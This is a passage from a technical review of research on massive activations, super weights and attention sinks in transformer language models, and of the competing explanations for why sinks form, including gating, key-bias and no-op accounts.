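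Yu and colleagues also removed the weight and then restored the massive activation by hand. This recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the weight must matter in some other way too. It writes to the same channel at every token, and its much smaller effects on ordinary tokens may add up. Without the weight, the model gives far more probability to very common words. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81%. With the weight removed, the most probable next word was "the", at 9%.

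Most of the models Yu and colleagues examined have at most three super weights, but Phi-3 mini has six. The super weight writes to channel 2533 in Llama 2 7B and to channel 4743 in Llama 2 13B. Mingjie Sun and colleagues list both as massive-activation channels.

Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the test with the published coordinates and found the same collapse in all five models they tried. Zeroing two weights in OLMo 1B, for example, raised perplexity from 13 to almost 48,000. In five other models, zeroing the largest-magnitude weights had no effect. But Yu and colleagues found super weights by looking for spikes in a block's input and output, and stressed that a super weight need not be the largest weight. The second experiment shows that size is a poor way to find super weights, but those five models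 may still have them, so the paper's conclusion that the phenomenon is not universal seems too strong.

Something similar occurs in mixture-of-experts models, in which a router chooses among several feed-forward networks for each token. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* reports that a very small number of these networks are pivotal to the model's computation.

### Inject, carry, cancel

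Shangwen Sun and colleagues tracked the extreme values block by block through seven Llama and Qwen models. One or two early blocks write them to the residual stream. The middle blocks barely change them, because what those blocks add to the same channels is typically 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Near the end, one or more blocks write values of about the same size and opposite sign, which returns the channels to a normal range before the model makes its prediction.

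The table lists the blocks responsible in six of the models. Each layer has an attention block followed by a feed-forward block, so odd numbers are attention blocks and even numbers are feed-forward blocks.

| Model | Number of blocks | Blocks that inject | Blocks that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 64 | 4 | 62 |
| Llama 2 13B | 80 | 8 | 78, 79 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 56 | 8, 10 | 54, 55 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 96 | 10 | 90, 92, 94, 95 |
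| Qwen3 8B | 72 | 14 | 70, 72 |
| Qwen3 14B | 80 | 14 | 79 |

Block 4 of Llama 2 7B is the feed-forward block of layer 2. Mingjie Sun and colleagues first saw massive activations in that layer, and Yu and colleagues located the super weight in its feed-forward block. Block 62 belongs to layer 31, which fits the earlier observation that the values stay constant until layer 30.

Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar explanation in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. In Qwen3 4B, they traced the jump to layer 7. The normalization step before that layer's feed-forward block has unusually large learned scales in some channels, and the first token's vector is strong in those channels. The feed-forward block then provides most of the amplification. The title may overstate how general the single-layer pattern is, since Qwen2.5 7B has two blocks that inject massive activations,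 and four super weights in OLMo 7B write to the same channel from four different layers.

The pattern also looks different in hybrid models, which replace much of the ordinary attention with a linear version that needs less compute. *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models* (2026) describes spikes just before the attention layers and plateaus between them.

### The feed-forward block as a quadratic amplifier

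How can a feed-forward block turn an input of ordinary size into a value in the thousands, and do this for only one or two tokens? Shangwen Sun and colleagues derive an answer from the block's formula. In Llama 2 7B, they found that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged for the tokens in question, so one can drop it. Write $g_i$ and $u_i$ for row $i$ of $W_{\text{gate}}$ and $W_{\text{up}}$. The value that the block writes to channel $k$ is then approximately

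$$\sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\,(g_i\cdot\tilde h)(u_i\cdot\tilde h) = \tilde h^\top U_k\,\tilde h, \qquad U_k=\sum_i W_{\text{down}}^{(k,i)}\, g_i u_i^\top$$

This is a quadratic form, meaning that every term contains a product of two input values. Replacing $U_k$ with the symmetric matrix $S_k = (U_k + U_k^\top)/2$ gives the same result for any input. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors $s_m$ with eigenvalues $\lambda_m$, so

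$$\tilde h^\top S_k\,\tilde h = \sum_m \lambda_m\,(s_m\cdot\tilde h)^2$$

For most channels, no eigenvalue stands out. For the massive-activation channels, one eigenvalue $\lambda$ is far larger than the rest, and we can ignore the other terms. After RMSNorm the input has length $\sqrt d$, so its dot product with the unit vector $s$ is $\sqrt d\cos\theta$, where $\theta$ is the angle between them. The output is therefore

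$$\lambda\left(\sqrt d\cos\theta\right)^2 = \lambda\, d\cos^2\theta$$

(The last line of the derivation in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* has $\lambda\sqrt d\cos\theta$, but the line before it contains the square, so this looks like a slip.)

If $d = 4{,}096$ and $\lambda = 1$, a token whose vector has a cosine of 0.7 with the direction $s$ gets a value of about 2,007 in this channel, while a token with a cosine of 0.02 gets about 1.6. The first token's cosine is 35 times as large, and squaring makes its value 1,225 times as large. A vector pointing in a random direction would get about 1 on average, because its average squared cosine is $1/d$.

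The formula explains why few channels have massive activations, since few have such a dominant eigenvalue. In Llama 2 7B, these channels occur only in the injecting and canceling blocks. The formula also explains why the affected channels activate together, since they share nearly the same direction $s$. Their values should then have a fixed ratio, set by their eigenvalues. The four values in Llama 2 7B are consistent with this, because 2,622/1,547 and 802/477 are both about 1.7, as expected if each pair belongs to one token.

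The square comes from an alignment in the weights. Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that where $W_{\text{down}}$ has an unusually large entry, the matching rows $g_i$ and $u_i$ point in almost the same direction. If $u_i = c\,g_i$, the product $(g_i\cdot\tilde h)(u_i\cdot\tilde h)$ is $c\,(g_i\cdot\tilde h)^2$. The super weight is the large entry that passes this square to the residual stream.

At position zero, attention applies a fixed matrix that turns almost any token's vector toward $s$. Periods and line breaks also turn toward $s$ because they attend mostly to themselves early in the network. Their embeddings are nearly parallel to RMSNorm's vector of learned scales, so their vectors are unusually long after normalization, which leads them to attend to themselves.

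*Demystifying Singular Defects in Large Language Models* (Wang et al., 2025) had already reported that a single input direction triggers these tokens and that first and later tokens reach that direction in different ways. Wang et al. attributed the sudden decay near the end of the model to negative eigenvalues. This fits the quadratic account, in which a negative $\lambda$ in a late block would cancel the value. But some of the canceling blocks in the table are attention blocks, which the derivation doesn't cover.

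### From extreme values to constant keys

The next attention block never sees the extreme values at their full size, because it reads a normalized vector. Consider a token with 4,096 channels, two of them at 1,000 and 500 and all the others at 1 or −1. The length of this vector is

$$\sqrt{1000^2+500^2+4094}\approx 1120$$

RMSNorm multiplies every entry by $64/1120$, or about 0.057. The two large entries become about 57 and 29, and the others shrink to about 0.06. No entry can exceed $\sqrt{4096} = 64$, however large it was before.

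A second token might have the same two large entries and an unrelated pattern of ones and minus ones in the other 4,094 channels. Before the injecting block, when all their entries were of ordinary size, the two tokens' vectors could have been nearly perpendicular. After it, the cosine between them is about 0.997, because the two large entries they share dominate both vectors. In Llama 2 7B, Shangwen Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of tokens with massive activations vary before the injecting block and have cosines close to 1 after it.

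If $w_a$ and $w_b$ are the rows of a head's key matrix $W_K$ that belong to the two large channels, the token's key is roughly

$$k \approx 57\,w_a + 29\,w_b$$

in every text and for any first token (before the model applies its position encoding). Training can therefore adjust the queries of a head to match this one fixed vector. In many heads, the queries of ordinary tokens lie closer to it than to the keys of other ordinary tokens, and these heads have a sink. In heads where this is not the case, attention depends on the content of the tokens.

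Mingjie Sun and colleagues found that from layer 3 of Llama 2 7B on, attention scores between ordinary tokens tend to be negative, while the scores for tokens with massive activations are slightly positive. This modest difference is enough for softmax to concentrate attention on those tokens. For example, if 100 ordinary tokens each have a score of −5 and the first token has a score of 1, the first token gets 80% of the attention.

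The same argument applies to the sink's value vector. It depends almost entirely on two rows of $W_V$, so if a head has small weights in those rows, the vector will be short in every text. This would produce the short value vectors that Gu and colleagues measured at the first token in Llama 3 8B.

The normalization example also helps explain the intervention results. Replacing 1,000 and 500 with their averages would barely change the key. Setting them to zero would raise the other entries from 0.06 to 1, giving the first token an ordinary key that differs from text to text. Every head that used the sink would then spread its attention over other tokens. Doubling the two values would change the larger one's normalized value of 57 by less than 0.1, so sinks do not explain why the values keep growing once they are large.

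Massive activations are probably not the only way to produce a constant key. Shi and colleagues found the strongest sinks in layer 8 of Qwen3 4B, right after the jump, but a sink was already visible in layer 7's attention, which runs before that layer's feed-forward block. They suggest that the first token's vector had a fixed direction by then, and that the feed-forward block then amplified it. This would also explain why some Qwen3 prompts in Yang and Song's experiment formed a sink three layers before the extreme activation. Some models trained with a different normalization have sinks but no massive activations.

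### A single controlling channel

Shangwen Sun and colleagues' derivation assumes that SiLU leaves its input almost unchanged. Mao, Chen and colleagues checked this assumption in six models in *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models* (October 2026) by comparing the vector before and after SiLU. If the assumption holds, the cosine between the two vectors and the ratio of their lengths should both be near 1. In Llama 2 7B they were 0.97 and 0.81, which is roughly acceptable. In Qwen2.5 1.5B they were 0.23 and 0.16, and none of the other four models met the condition either.

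The quadratic growth survives without the assumption. Mao and colleagues noticed that the input to the injecting block has an outlier of its own. In Llama 3.2 1B, channel 894 of the normalized vector averages 8.81 at the first token. In the example they plot, every other channel of that token is below 2, and channel 894 is between about −0.8 and 1.0 at the other four tokens. Call the value in this channel $x$. When $x$ is large and positive, SiLU passes on the hidden units with a positive gate weight for the channel and shuts off those with a negative one. The output then approaches

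$$x^2\sum_j \alpha_j\,\omega_j$$

where $\omega_j$ is column $j$ of $W_{\text{down}}$, rescaled to length 1. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ is the product of unit $j$'s gate weight and up weight for the channel and the original length of the column, or zero if the gate weight is negative.

In Llama 3.2 1B, one hidden unit accounts for 99.98% of the sum of the squared coefficients. Its column of $W_{\text{down}}$ has a few huge entries in the channels where the massive activations appear, so the block writes a scaled copy of this column. The other five models need two or three columns, which have similar shapes. One of the two columns in Llama 2 7B belongs to hidden unit 7890, whose connection to channel 2533 is the super weight.

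To test whether the channel itself triggers the effect, Mao and colleagues fed the block random vectors with a few large entries. Massive activations appeared in the output when they moved the largest entry to channel 894, but not when they moved it to channel 0 or channel 1742.

They also ran the model on ten ordinary sentences while changing only channel 894 of the 2,048 in the first token's vector, at the input to the second layer's feed-forward block, and measured attention in the next layer. Their sink score is the share of attention that the first token receives, averaged over all heads, whereas the sink rate counts heads above a threshold. The score was 0.89 at the channel's normal value of 8.81. Setting the channel to −7.5 or lower reduced the score to about 0.46, roughly half, and setting it to −25 eliminated the massive activations.

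The phrase "single controlling channel" overstates the result, because the score stayed near 0.89 for every value down to −2.5. That range includes zero, so deleting the channel's contribution doesn't remove the sink, and other channels must be able to sustain it. Weakening the sink takes a value below −2.5, which presumably forces the gate shut. Even then, the score of 0.46 is higher than an even spread would give. In a sentence of ten tokens, for example, heads that spread attention evenly would give the first token an average of 0.29.

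The simpler formula, $\lambda d\cos^2\theta$, cannot account for this dependence on sign because $\cos^2\theta$ is the same for a vector and its opposite. It therefore predicts massive activations at both large positive and large negative values. Mao and colleagues found them only at large positive values in Llama 3.2 1B. In the two Qwen models and Ministral 3B, a large negative value triggers them.

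Mao and colleagues did not study mixture-of-experts models, and they acknowledge that some models may require an explanation involving several channels. They also leave open why the outliers form in one channel rather than another. Chance seems to play a large part. McClendon and colleagues compared three training runs of Pythia 410M that differed only in their random seed, and the runs shared none of their three largest first-token channels. Chat training does not seem to move the outliers, since Yu and colleagues found the super weights of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B at the same coordinates in the chat versions. Anyone who wants to edit or mask these channels therefore has to locate them in each newly pretrained model, but probably not again in each fine-tuned version.

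## Why models develop attention sinks: the competing explanations

The circuits that produce sinks give one token a key that matches the queries of many heads in every text. This mechanism doesn't explain why it helps a model to send so much attention to a token that contributes so little. Researchers have proposed that the sink switches idle heads off, that it supplies a constant the architecture lacks, that it keeps tokens from blending together over many layers, and that it biases heads toward nearby context. Some of these proposals describe the same thing in different ways, while others make opposite predictions. Several teams have trained models from scratch to test the proposals.

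### Switching a head off

The most common explanation is that sinks let attention heads have almost no effect when no token is relevant. Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, so they can't all be zero. But if most of the weight goes to a sink whose value vector is close to zero, the head changes almost nothing. Researchers call this a no-op, after the computer instruction that does nothing.

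*Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) describes a clear example in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B. One head attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning-of-sequence token (BOS). In the paper's example, the apostrophe has the longest value vector and BOS the shortest, so the head changes the current token's representation a lot after an apostrophe and very little elsewhere.

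A sink with a value of exactly zero works like a volume control. If the sink gets weight $w$, the head's output is

$$\sum_{j\neq\text{sink}} a_j v_j = (1-w)\sum_{j\neq\text{sink}} b_j v_j$$

where the $b_j$ are the weights softmax would give the other tokens if the sink did not exist. The sink multiplies the head's ordinary output by $1-w$ and leaves the proportions among the other tokens as they were. Because $w$ depends on the query, the factor can be near 1 at one position and near 0 at the next.

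Turning a head off in this way takes a larger score in longer texts. If the sink's score exceeds the score of each of $n$ other tokens by $\Delta$, then

$$w = \frac{e^{\Delta}}{e^{\Delta}+n}$$

If the sink's attention logit is 6 higher than every other token's, the sink gets 99% of the attention when there are 4 other tokens, but only 29% when there are 999. Getting 99% with 999 other tokens requires a lead of $\ln(99\cdot 999)$, or about 11.5.

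In the simplified model of Peng and colleagues, an idle head can't bring its output close to zero by spreading its attention evenly, because the value vectors share a part that doesn't cancel. With values of length 1 and an expected dot product of 0.4, the average of 999 values still has a length of 0.63. If the head instead had a sink whose attention score before the softmax was only 6 higher than the other tokens' scores, its output would have a length of about 0.45 in a text of 1,000 tokens and less than 0.01 in a text of five.

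The no-op account fails for any head whose sink has a value vector of ordinary length. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, turn this into a bound. Suppose a head gives the sink at least $1-\varepsilon$ of its attention, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no value vector is longer than $V_{\max}$. The other tokens then contribute at most $\varepsilon V_{\max}$, so

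$$\lVert v_{\text{sink}}\rVert \le \frac{\delta+\varepsilon V_{\max}}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If the sink receives 95% of the attention, the output can be at most 0.02 long, and the longest value vector has length 1, then the sink's value vector can be at most 0.074 long. The account therefore requires the first token to have a short value vector, which is what Gu and colleagues measured in Llama 3 8B.

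Sinks are missing from the earliest layers of some models, which looks odd if no-ops are useful everywhere. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* found no BOS sinks in the first two layers of its three models at any point in training, and suggests that a no-op becomes useful only after two layers of attention have mixed the tokens. But Gemma's apostrophe head is in the first layer. Peng and colleagues' figures for Llama 3.1 8B also imply that about 68% of the heads in its first two layers have a sink when the text starts with BOS, and almost none do when it doesn't. The simpler explanation seems to be that no-ops are useful from the start, but the model needs two layers to identify the first token when no BOS embedding marks it.

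### Heads that work only on some texts

If a sink is an off state, the same head should be on at other times. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (Guo, Pai et al., 2024) studied this with a toy language of 64 characters. After most characters, the next one depends only on the current one, with probabilities taken from Shakespeare. The exceptions are three trigger characters, "t", "e" and the space, each of which is followed by a copy of the character before it. A feed-forward block alone can predict what follows an ordinary character, because it needs information only from the current position, but copying requires attention.

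Guo and colleagues trained a transformer with one layer and one head on this language. At the three triggers, the head attended to the preceding character. At all other characters, it attended to BOS, whose value vector had become very short. They call a head active where it contributes a lot to the residual stream and dormant where it contributes little. In Llama 2 7B, they found a head in layer 16 that has a varied attention pattern on GitHub code but concentrates its attention on the first token on Wikipedia text.

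This account extends the no-op account by predicting that a head that is dormant on one kind of text is active on another. Heads that stayed dormant on every kind of text would count against it. The Llama head is a good illustration, but one example doesn't show how many sink heads behave this way.

Guo and colleagues also propose how the pattern arises in training. The more attention BOS gets, the more damage any content in its value vector does at positions where the head should be idle, so training shrinks the vector. A shorter vector makes it safer to send more attention to BOS. The two changes reinforce each other until all other tokens give BOS nearly the same score. Checkpoints of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo show the same development. The proposed mechanism assumes that an idle state is useful.

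### A constant key

Gu and colleagues describe the sink as a key bias. Attention in Llama models has no learned biases, and in their explanation the first token acts as one by providing a constant key that absorbs surplus attention. If so, giving the model such a key directly should stop the surplus from going to the first token. The explanation would be wrong if the first token still received it.

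They tested this with Llama-style models of about 60 million parameters, which ordinarily had a first-token sink rate of 18.2%. When they gave every head one extra learned key with a value fixed at zero, 73.3% of heads had a sink on the extra key and none had one on the first token. Validation loss was 3.72, compared with 3.73 without it. Adding a learned constant to each head's output, with no extra key, left the first-token sink rate at 17.5%.

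The last comparison separates two ideas that are both called bias: a constant that a network adds to its outputs, and a place to put attention. Mingjie Sun and colleagues compared massive activations to the first. In support, Su and colleagues cite measurements showing that the sink's contribution to a head's output hardly varies from token to token. But that contribution could also be very small. Gu and colleagues' models performed no worse when it was exactly zero, so they needed a place to put attention but not a constant output.

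A further experiment made the extra key less suitable for a no-op. Gu and colleagues fixed its value to a vector of a chosen length, pointing along one coordinate:

| Length of the extra value | Sink rate on the extra key | Sink rate on the first token |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.3% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 70.0% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 44.4% | 3.7% |
| 20 | 1.5% | 25.9% |

As the sink token's value grew, the sink moved back to the first token, whose value training could still shrink. This is some of the best evidence for the no-op account, because only the sink's content was changed and the heads shifted their attention away from it.

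The other way to test the account is to drop the requirement that attention weights add up to one. Gu and colleagues replaced the exponential in softmax with a sigmoid, which gives each token a weight between 0 and 1. When they divided these weights by their sum, 30.2% of heads had a sink, compared with 0.4% when they didn't. In models with a billion parameters, the sink rate was 45.1% with softmax and 2.5% with undivided sigmoid weights. The loss was slightly higher with the undivided weights, at 3.10 instead of 3.07.

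### A proof that some heads need a sink

These experiments show what trained models do, but training might have found another solution. Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proves that softmax transformers need attention sinks to solve one particular task.

In this task, a token is a vector with at least five coordinates. The first three are labels: one marks BOS, one marks a trigger, and one marks every other token. The remaining coordinates hold random content, except that BOS has none. A single trigger appears at a random position $j$, counting BOS as position 1. The correct output is the average of all tokens after BOS up to and including the trigger, and zero everywhere else:

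$$y^{(i)} = \begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{j-1}\displaystyle\sum_{k=2}^{j} x^{(k)} & \text{if } i=j\\[2mm] 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This imitates a head like the one in Gemma that acts only after an apostrophe. Ran-Milo measures a model's largest error over all inputs and positions.

Under the theorem, for any small $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ there is an error level $\eta$ such that every single-layer softmax model with error at most $\eta$ gives BOS at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the attention at all non-trigger positions, with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the inputs. The proof is by contradiction.

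1. Suppose the head gives some ordinary token a fixed share of its attention at an idle position, however small the error gets. The output there has to be almost zero. Ordinary tokens can't achieve this by canceling each other, because the output must also be almost zero in shorter texts that contain fewer of them. The token's own value vector must therefore be almost zero.
2. Content is random, so this must hold for a whole range of tokens. The range includes two tokens, $z$ and $z'$, that differ clearly in one content coordinate and agree in all others.
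3. Now consider the texts "BOS, $z$, trigger" and "BOS, $z'$, trigger". The correct outputs at the trigger differ by $(z-z')/2$. But $z$ and $z'$ have almost no value vectors, and neither does BOS, because the correct output at its own position is zero. Only the trigger's value vector is left, and changing its weight moves the output along a single line. There are at least two content coordinates, so one can choose $z$ and $z'$ such that their difference does not lie along that line. The model must get at least one of the two texts wrong.

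If a head must output information about ordinary tokens at the trigger, their value vectors can't be zero. At positions where the head should output nothing, its attention therefore has to go to BOS, the only other token available.

The task is easy without normalization. Ran-Milo uses ReLU attention, which sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by the number of tokens after BOS. Suppose the score is the attending token's trigger label times the sum of the attended token's trigger and ordinary labels. At the trigger, every token after BOS then gets a score of 1, and the head outputs exactly their average. At every other position, all scores are 0, so the output is 0. BOS never gets any attention. As the theory predicts, small trained models put nearly all idle attention on BOS under softmax and almost none under ReLU.

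The proof extends to any attention formula whose weights always add up to more than some fixed positive number, as long as adding a token never raises the weights of the others. It doesn't cover the gpt-oss models, because their extra softmax term lets the weights add up to almost zero. Yang and Song still found sinks in gpt-oss, which shows that models can develop sinks even when their architecture makes them unnecessary.

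For models with several layers, Ran-Milo proves only the weaker result that at least one layer must have a sink at some idle position. In a trained model with four layers of four heads, one head in the last layer gave BOS almost no attention while others had strong sinks. The theorem also leaves out feed-forward blocks and residual connections, and it requires an output of almost exactly zero. In a real model, a later block can subtract a known constant, and a small disturbance may hardly raise the average loss. So the theorem shows that a softmax head with a strict on-off job needs a sink, but not how many heads in Llama have such a job.

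### Limiting how information spreads

Barbero and colleagues propose a function for the network as a whole. Each attention layer mixes information between tokens, and after many layers the vectors of different tokens could become too similar to be useful. They call this over-mixing and argue that sinks slow it down. To make this precise, they bound how much the final vector of token $j$ can change when the initial vector of token $i$ changes:

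$$\left\lVert \frac{\partial v_j^{(L)}}{\partial v_i^{(0)}} \right\rVert \le C^L \sum_{\text{paths } i\to j}\; \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \bar\alpha^{(\ell)}$$

A path goes from $i$ to $j$, visiting one position per layer. The factors $\bar\alpha$ are the attention weights along the path, summed over heads, plus a term for staying at the same position. The constant $C$ limits how much any layer can stretch its input. If sinks take 90% of the attention at three steps where a path moves between ordinary tokens, the product for that path becomes a thousand times smaller.

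As a direct test, Barbero and colleagues changed one word in a prompt for Gemma 7B, for example "greatest" to "best", and tracked how the vectors of other tokens changed. The disturbance spread much further when they removed BOS, and the attention maps became smoother. However, this may be partly because removing BOS damages the model, which could also make it more sensitive to a changed word. When they trained small models with BOS always first and then removed it, the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56.

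The account does make two risky predictions: sinks should be stronger in larger models and in models trained on longer texts. In the Llama 3.1 family, the share of heads that give BOS more than 80% of their attention was 46% at 8 billion parameters, 73% at 70 billion and 78% at 405 billion. (This threshold is stricter than the usual 30%.) But Gu and colleagues compared sizes within five model families and saw a clear increase only in Pythia. To test the effect of text length, Barbero and colleagues trained models of 120 million parameters on the same total amount of text, cut into pieces of different lengths. Models trained on 128-token pieces had almost no sinks, and the sink rate rose with length until it leveled off.

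### Changing one part of a 7B model at a time

Shangwen Sun and colleagues tested several explanations at a larger scale. They trained a Llama-style model with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then repeated the training with one setting changed. Their baseline had a sink rate of 46.0% and a largest activation of 3,818.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink rate | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
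| None (baseline) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Twice as much training text | 9.5 | 63.3% | 1,848 |
| No weight decay | 10.4 | 33.8% | 12,275 |
| Second normalization after each block | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| The same, but input normalization only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh instead of normalization | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Attention blocks instead of feed-forward blocks | 10.8 | 73.9% | 637 |
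| Head size 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1% | 291 |
| Loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

The normalization experiments show that attention sinks can form without massive activations. Adding a second normalization at the end of each block limits what the block can add to the residual stream. This reduced the largest value from 3,818 to 520 in one version and to 92 in the other, but hardly changed the sink rate. DynamicTanh squeezes each channel into a fixed range separately, so one huge channel can't shrink all the others. Models trained with it had more sinks than the baseline and no massive activations. Large values followed by normalization can give the first token a constant key, but in these models the key evidently becomes constant in some other way. Sinks don't require the quadratic amplifier in the feed-forward block either, since the model with no feed-forward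 blocks had the highest sink rate in the table.

The sink rate and the largest value can also move in opposite directions. When Sun and colleagues counted the loss only at late positions, the sink rate fell to 13.0% while the largest value grew tenfold. Turning off weight decay, which pulls weights toward zero during training, also lowered the sink rate and raised the largest value, while doubling the training text did the opposite. We therefore learn little about one phenomenon in a model by measuring only the other.

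Sun and colleagues suggest that the sink rate indicates how well training went, because poorly chosen settings tended to lower it. With a quarter of the baseline learning rate, for example, the sink rate was 18.6% and perplexity was 11.8. But the connection is loose at best, because when they kept the learning rate at its maximum instead of lowering it over time, the sink rate rose to 56.8% even though perplexity got worse, from 10.1 to 10.7.

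Head size strongly affected the sink rate. With the total size of all heads in a layer held constant, the sink rate was 11.0% for 512 heads of size 8 and 52.1% for 16 heads of size 256. Sun and colleagues' geometric explanation is that the sink's key has little room in a small head to differ from all other keys, so the head can't produce a large score lead. This fits the arithmetic of the no-op account, in which a lead of 6 is nearly useless against a thousand tokens.

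The context-length experiments are the most informative about function. Sun and colleagues wanted to test an earlier suggestion that sinks bias certain heads toward nearby tokens. They observed that sink heads mostly give their remaining attention to tokens close to the query. If this is what sinks are for, a model that only ever has to predict from long contexts should have fewer of them. They varied the range of positions that counted toward the training loss:

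| Positions counted in the loss | Perplexity | Sink rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 12.4 | 42.1% |
| 1 to 1,024 | 10.6 | 46.3% |
| 1 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 46.0% |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 10.1 | 8.0% |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2% |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 10.0 | 5.8% |

The maximum length made little difference, but leaving out the early positions removed most of the sinks. A drop in the number of positions counted doesn't explain this, since the range from 1,024 to 5,120 is as wide as the baseline's. Sun and colleagues conclude that sinks are a by-product of training on short contexts, where the model can easily use the first token to reduce the influence of distant text.

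The prediction held, but the equation for $1-w$ limits how the result can be interpreted. A sink with a zero value vector can't shift a head's attention from distant to nearby tokens, because it leaves the ratio of their weights unchanged. It can only reduce the head's whole output at positions where nothing nearby matches and many distant tokens would otherwise share the attention. The short-range account is therefore the no-op account with an added claim about what the sink suppresses.

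The result is a problem for the over-mixing account. A model that makes all its predictions from more than a thousand tokens should need the most protection, but it had the fewest sinks. Barbero and colleagues' results on maximum length are easier to reconcile with those of Sun and colleagues, because Barbero and colleagues' sinks had mostly disappeared at 128 tokens and Sun and colleagues did not go below 256. The two teams' models also differed in size by a factor of almost 60.

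Long contexts may make sinks less useful for a simpler reason. Suppose a head averages $n$ tokens evenly. In the simplified model with dot products of 0.4, the part of that average that changes from text to text has length $\sqrt{0.6/n}$, which is 0.39 for 4 tokens but only 0.02 for 1,024. A head that spreads its attention evenly over a thousand tokens therefore adds nearly the same vector every time, and later blocks could learn to subtract it. If this is right, the idle heads in Sun and colleagues' long-context models should spread their attention nearly evenly.

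### Giving each head a real gate

If a sink acts as a gate, then a model with actual gates shouldn't need one. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, added gates to models from Alibaba's Qwen team:

$$Y' = Y \odot \sigma(XW_\theta)$$

Here $Y$ is the output of the attention heads, $X$ is the normalized vector at the same position, $W_\theta$ is a learned matrix, and the sigmoid $\sigma$ produces factors between 0 and 1. When its factors are near 0, a head can output almost nothing regardless of which tokens it attends to.

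The gate reduced the first token's average share of attention from 46.7% to 4.8%, and its share in layer 21 from 83% to 4%. The models also performed better. In a mixture-of-experts model with 15 billion parameters, perplexity fell from 6.03 to 5.76, and the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 58.8 to 60.8. A version of the gate with a single factor per head did nearly as well and added only 1.6 million parameters.

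These gains don't prove that sinks are harmful, because Qiu and colleagues attribute them partly to the gate's nonlinearity, which lets a head compute things it couldn't before. But the result refutes the stronger claim of Barbero and colleagues that sinks are necessary for learning to use long contexts. Gated models scored over 10 points higher on RULER, a long-context test, when Qiu and colleagues extended them to longer texts. A weaker form of the over-mixing account could still be true, since a closed gate also stops a head from mixing tokens.

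Shangwen Sun and colleagues then tested which kind of gate can replace a sink:

| Gate | Sink rate | Largest value |
|---|---|---|
| One per head, computed from the current vector | 6.4% | 186 |
| One shared by all heads, computed from the current vector | 31.2% | 316 |
| One per head, computed from the position | 41.1% | 1,755 |
| One per head, the same for every input | 41.3% | 1,884 |

Only the first kind of gate removed most sinks, as the algebra would suggest. The factor $1-w$ differs between heads and depends on the context, so a gate must also do both to replace it. The shared gate is another case in which large values almost disappear while many sinks remain.

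Peng and colleagues improved models by helping them form sinks earlier, so getting rid of sinks isn't the only way to improve a model. In one method, they left the prediction made at the BOS position out of the training loss, so that this position didn't have to carry any information about the text. In the other, they reserved some channels of the residual stream for position zero and the rest for all other positions. Both methods beat the ordinary transformer and performed about as well as gated attention. Together with the gating results, this suggests that models benefit from an easy way to switch heads off, and that it matters less whether a sink or a gate provides it.

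*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (Rizwan, Salam and Uddin, September 2026) tested newer designs on models with about a million parameters. In one design, three out of four layers use linear attention with a fixed-size memory, a pattern copied from Kimi K3, which has a million-token context window. The task was to find a value hidden in a text of random and repeating symbols.

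In Rizwan and colleagues' clearest result, models with ordinary softmax attention gave the first token 31.6% of their attention when the loss covered every position, but 4.9% when it covered only the final answer. The models found the hidden value about equally often in both cases (32.0% and 33.3% of the time). The no-op account predicts this drop in attention, because heads need an off state mainly at positions where the model has to produce something and they have nothing to add. Rizwan and colleagues conclude that the training objective, not the architecture, produces the sink. That goes too far, because Gu and colleagues removed sinks by changing only the attention formula.

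The rest of the test provides little evidence about the new designs. Adding a gate lowered first-token attention from 31.6% to 26.1%, but this attention ranged from 8.9% to 45.5% across three training runs of the ungated model. The gates were also still mostly open, with an average value of 0.69 after 1,500 training steps, compared with 0.12 in Qiu and colleagues' model after trillions of tokens. The models with linear attention never learned the task, and no test text was longer than 768 tokens. Whether sinks persist in a Kimi-style model at a million tokens is still unknown.

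### Where the explanations really conflict

The no-op, key-bias and active-dormant accounts are compatible because they describe the same off state. The no-op account describes it at a single position, the key-bias account as a missing part of the attention formula, and the active-dormant account across different texts. A result that refuted the no-op account would therefore undermine the other two.

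None of these explanations accounts for why the sink is usually the first token, which is a separate question about the attention mask. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) trained two-layer attention networks without position encodings, on data where position carried no information. Sinks still formed on the first token under a causal mask. When the mask let every token attend to the first several tokens, sinks formed on all of those.

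The necessity theorem seems to contradict the finding that models can do without sinks without performing worse. The theorem doesn't apply to gated and sigmoid models, whose heads can output zero without a sink. The long-context models of Sun and colleagues are harder to reconcile with it, because they use ordinary softmax but have a sink rate of 13% or less and match the baseline's perplexity in three of four runs. Therefore, either strict on-off heads must be less common or less important than the high sink rates of ordinary models suggest, or models must still work when idle heads produce small outputs that the theorem rules out.

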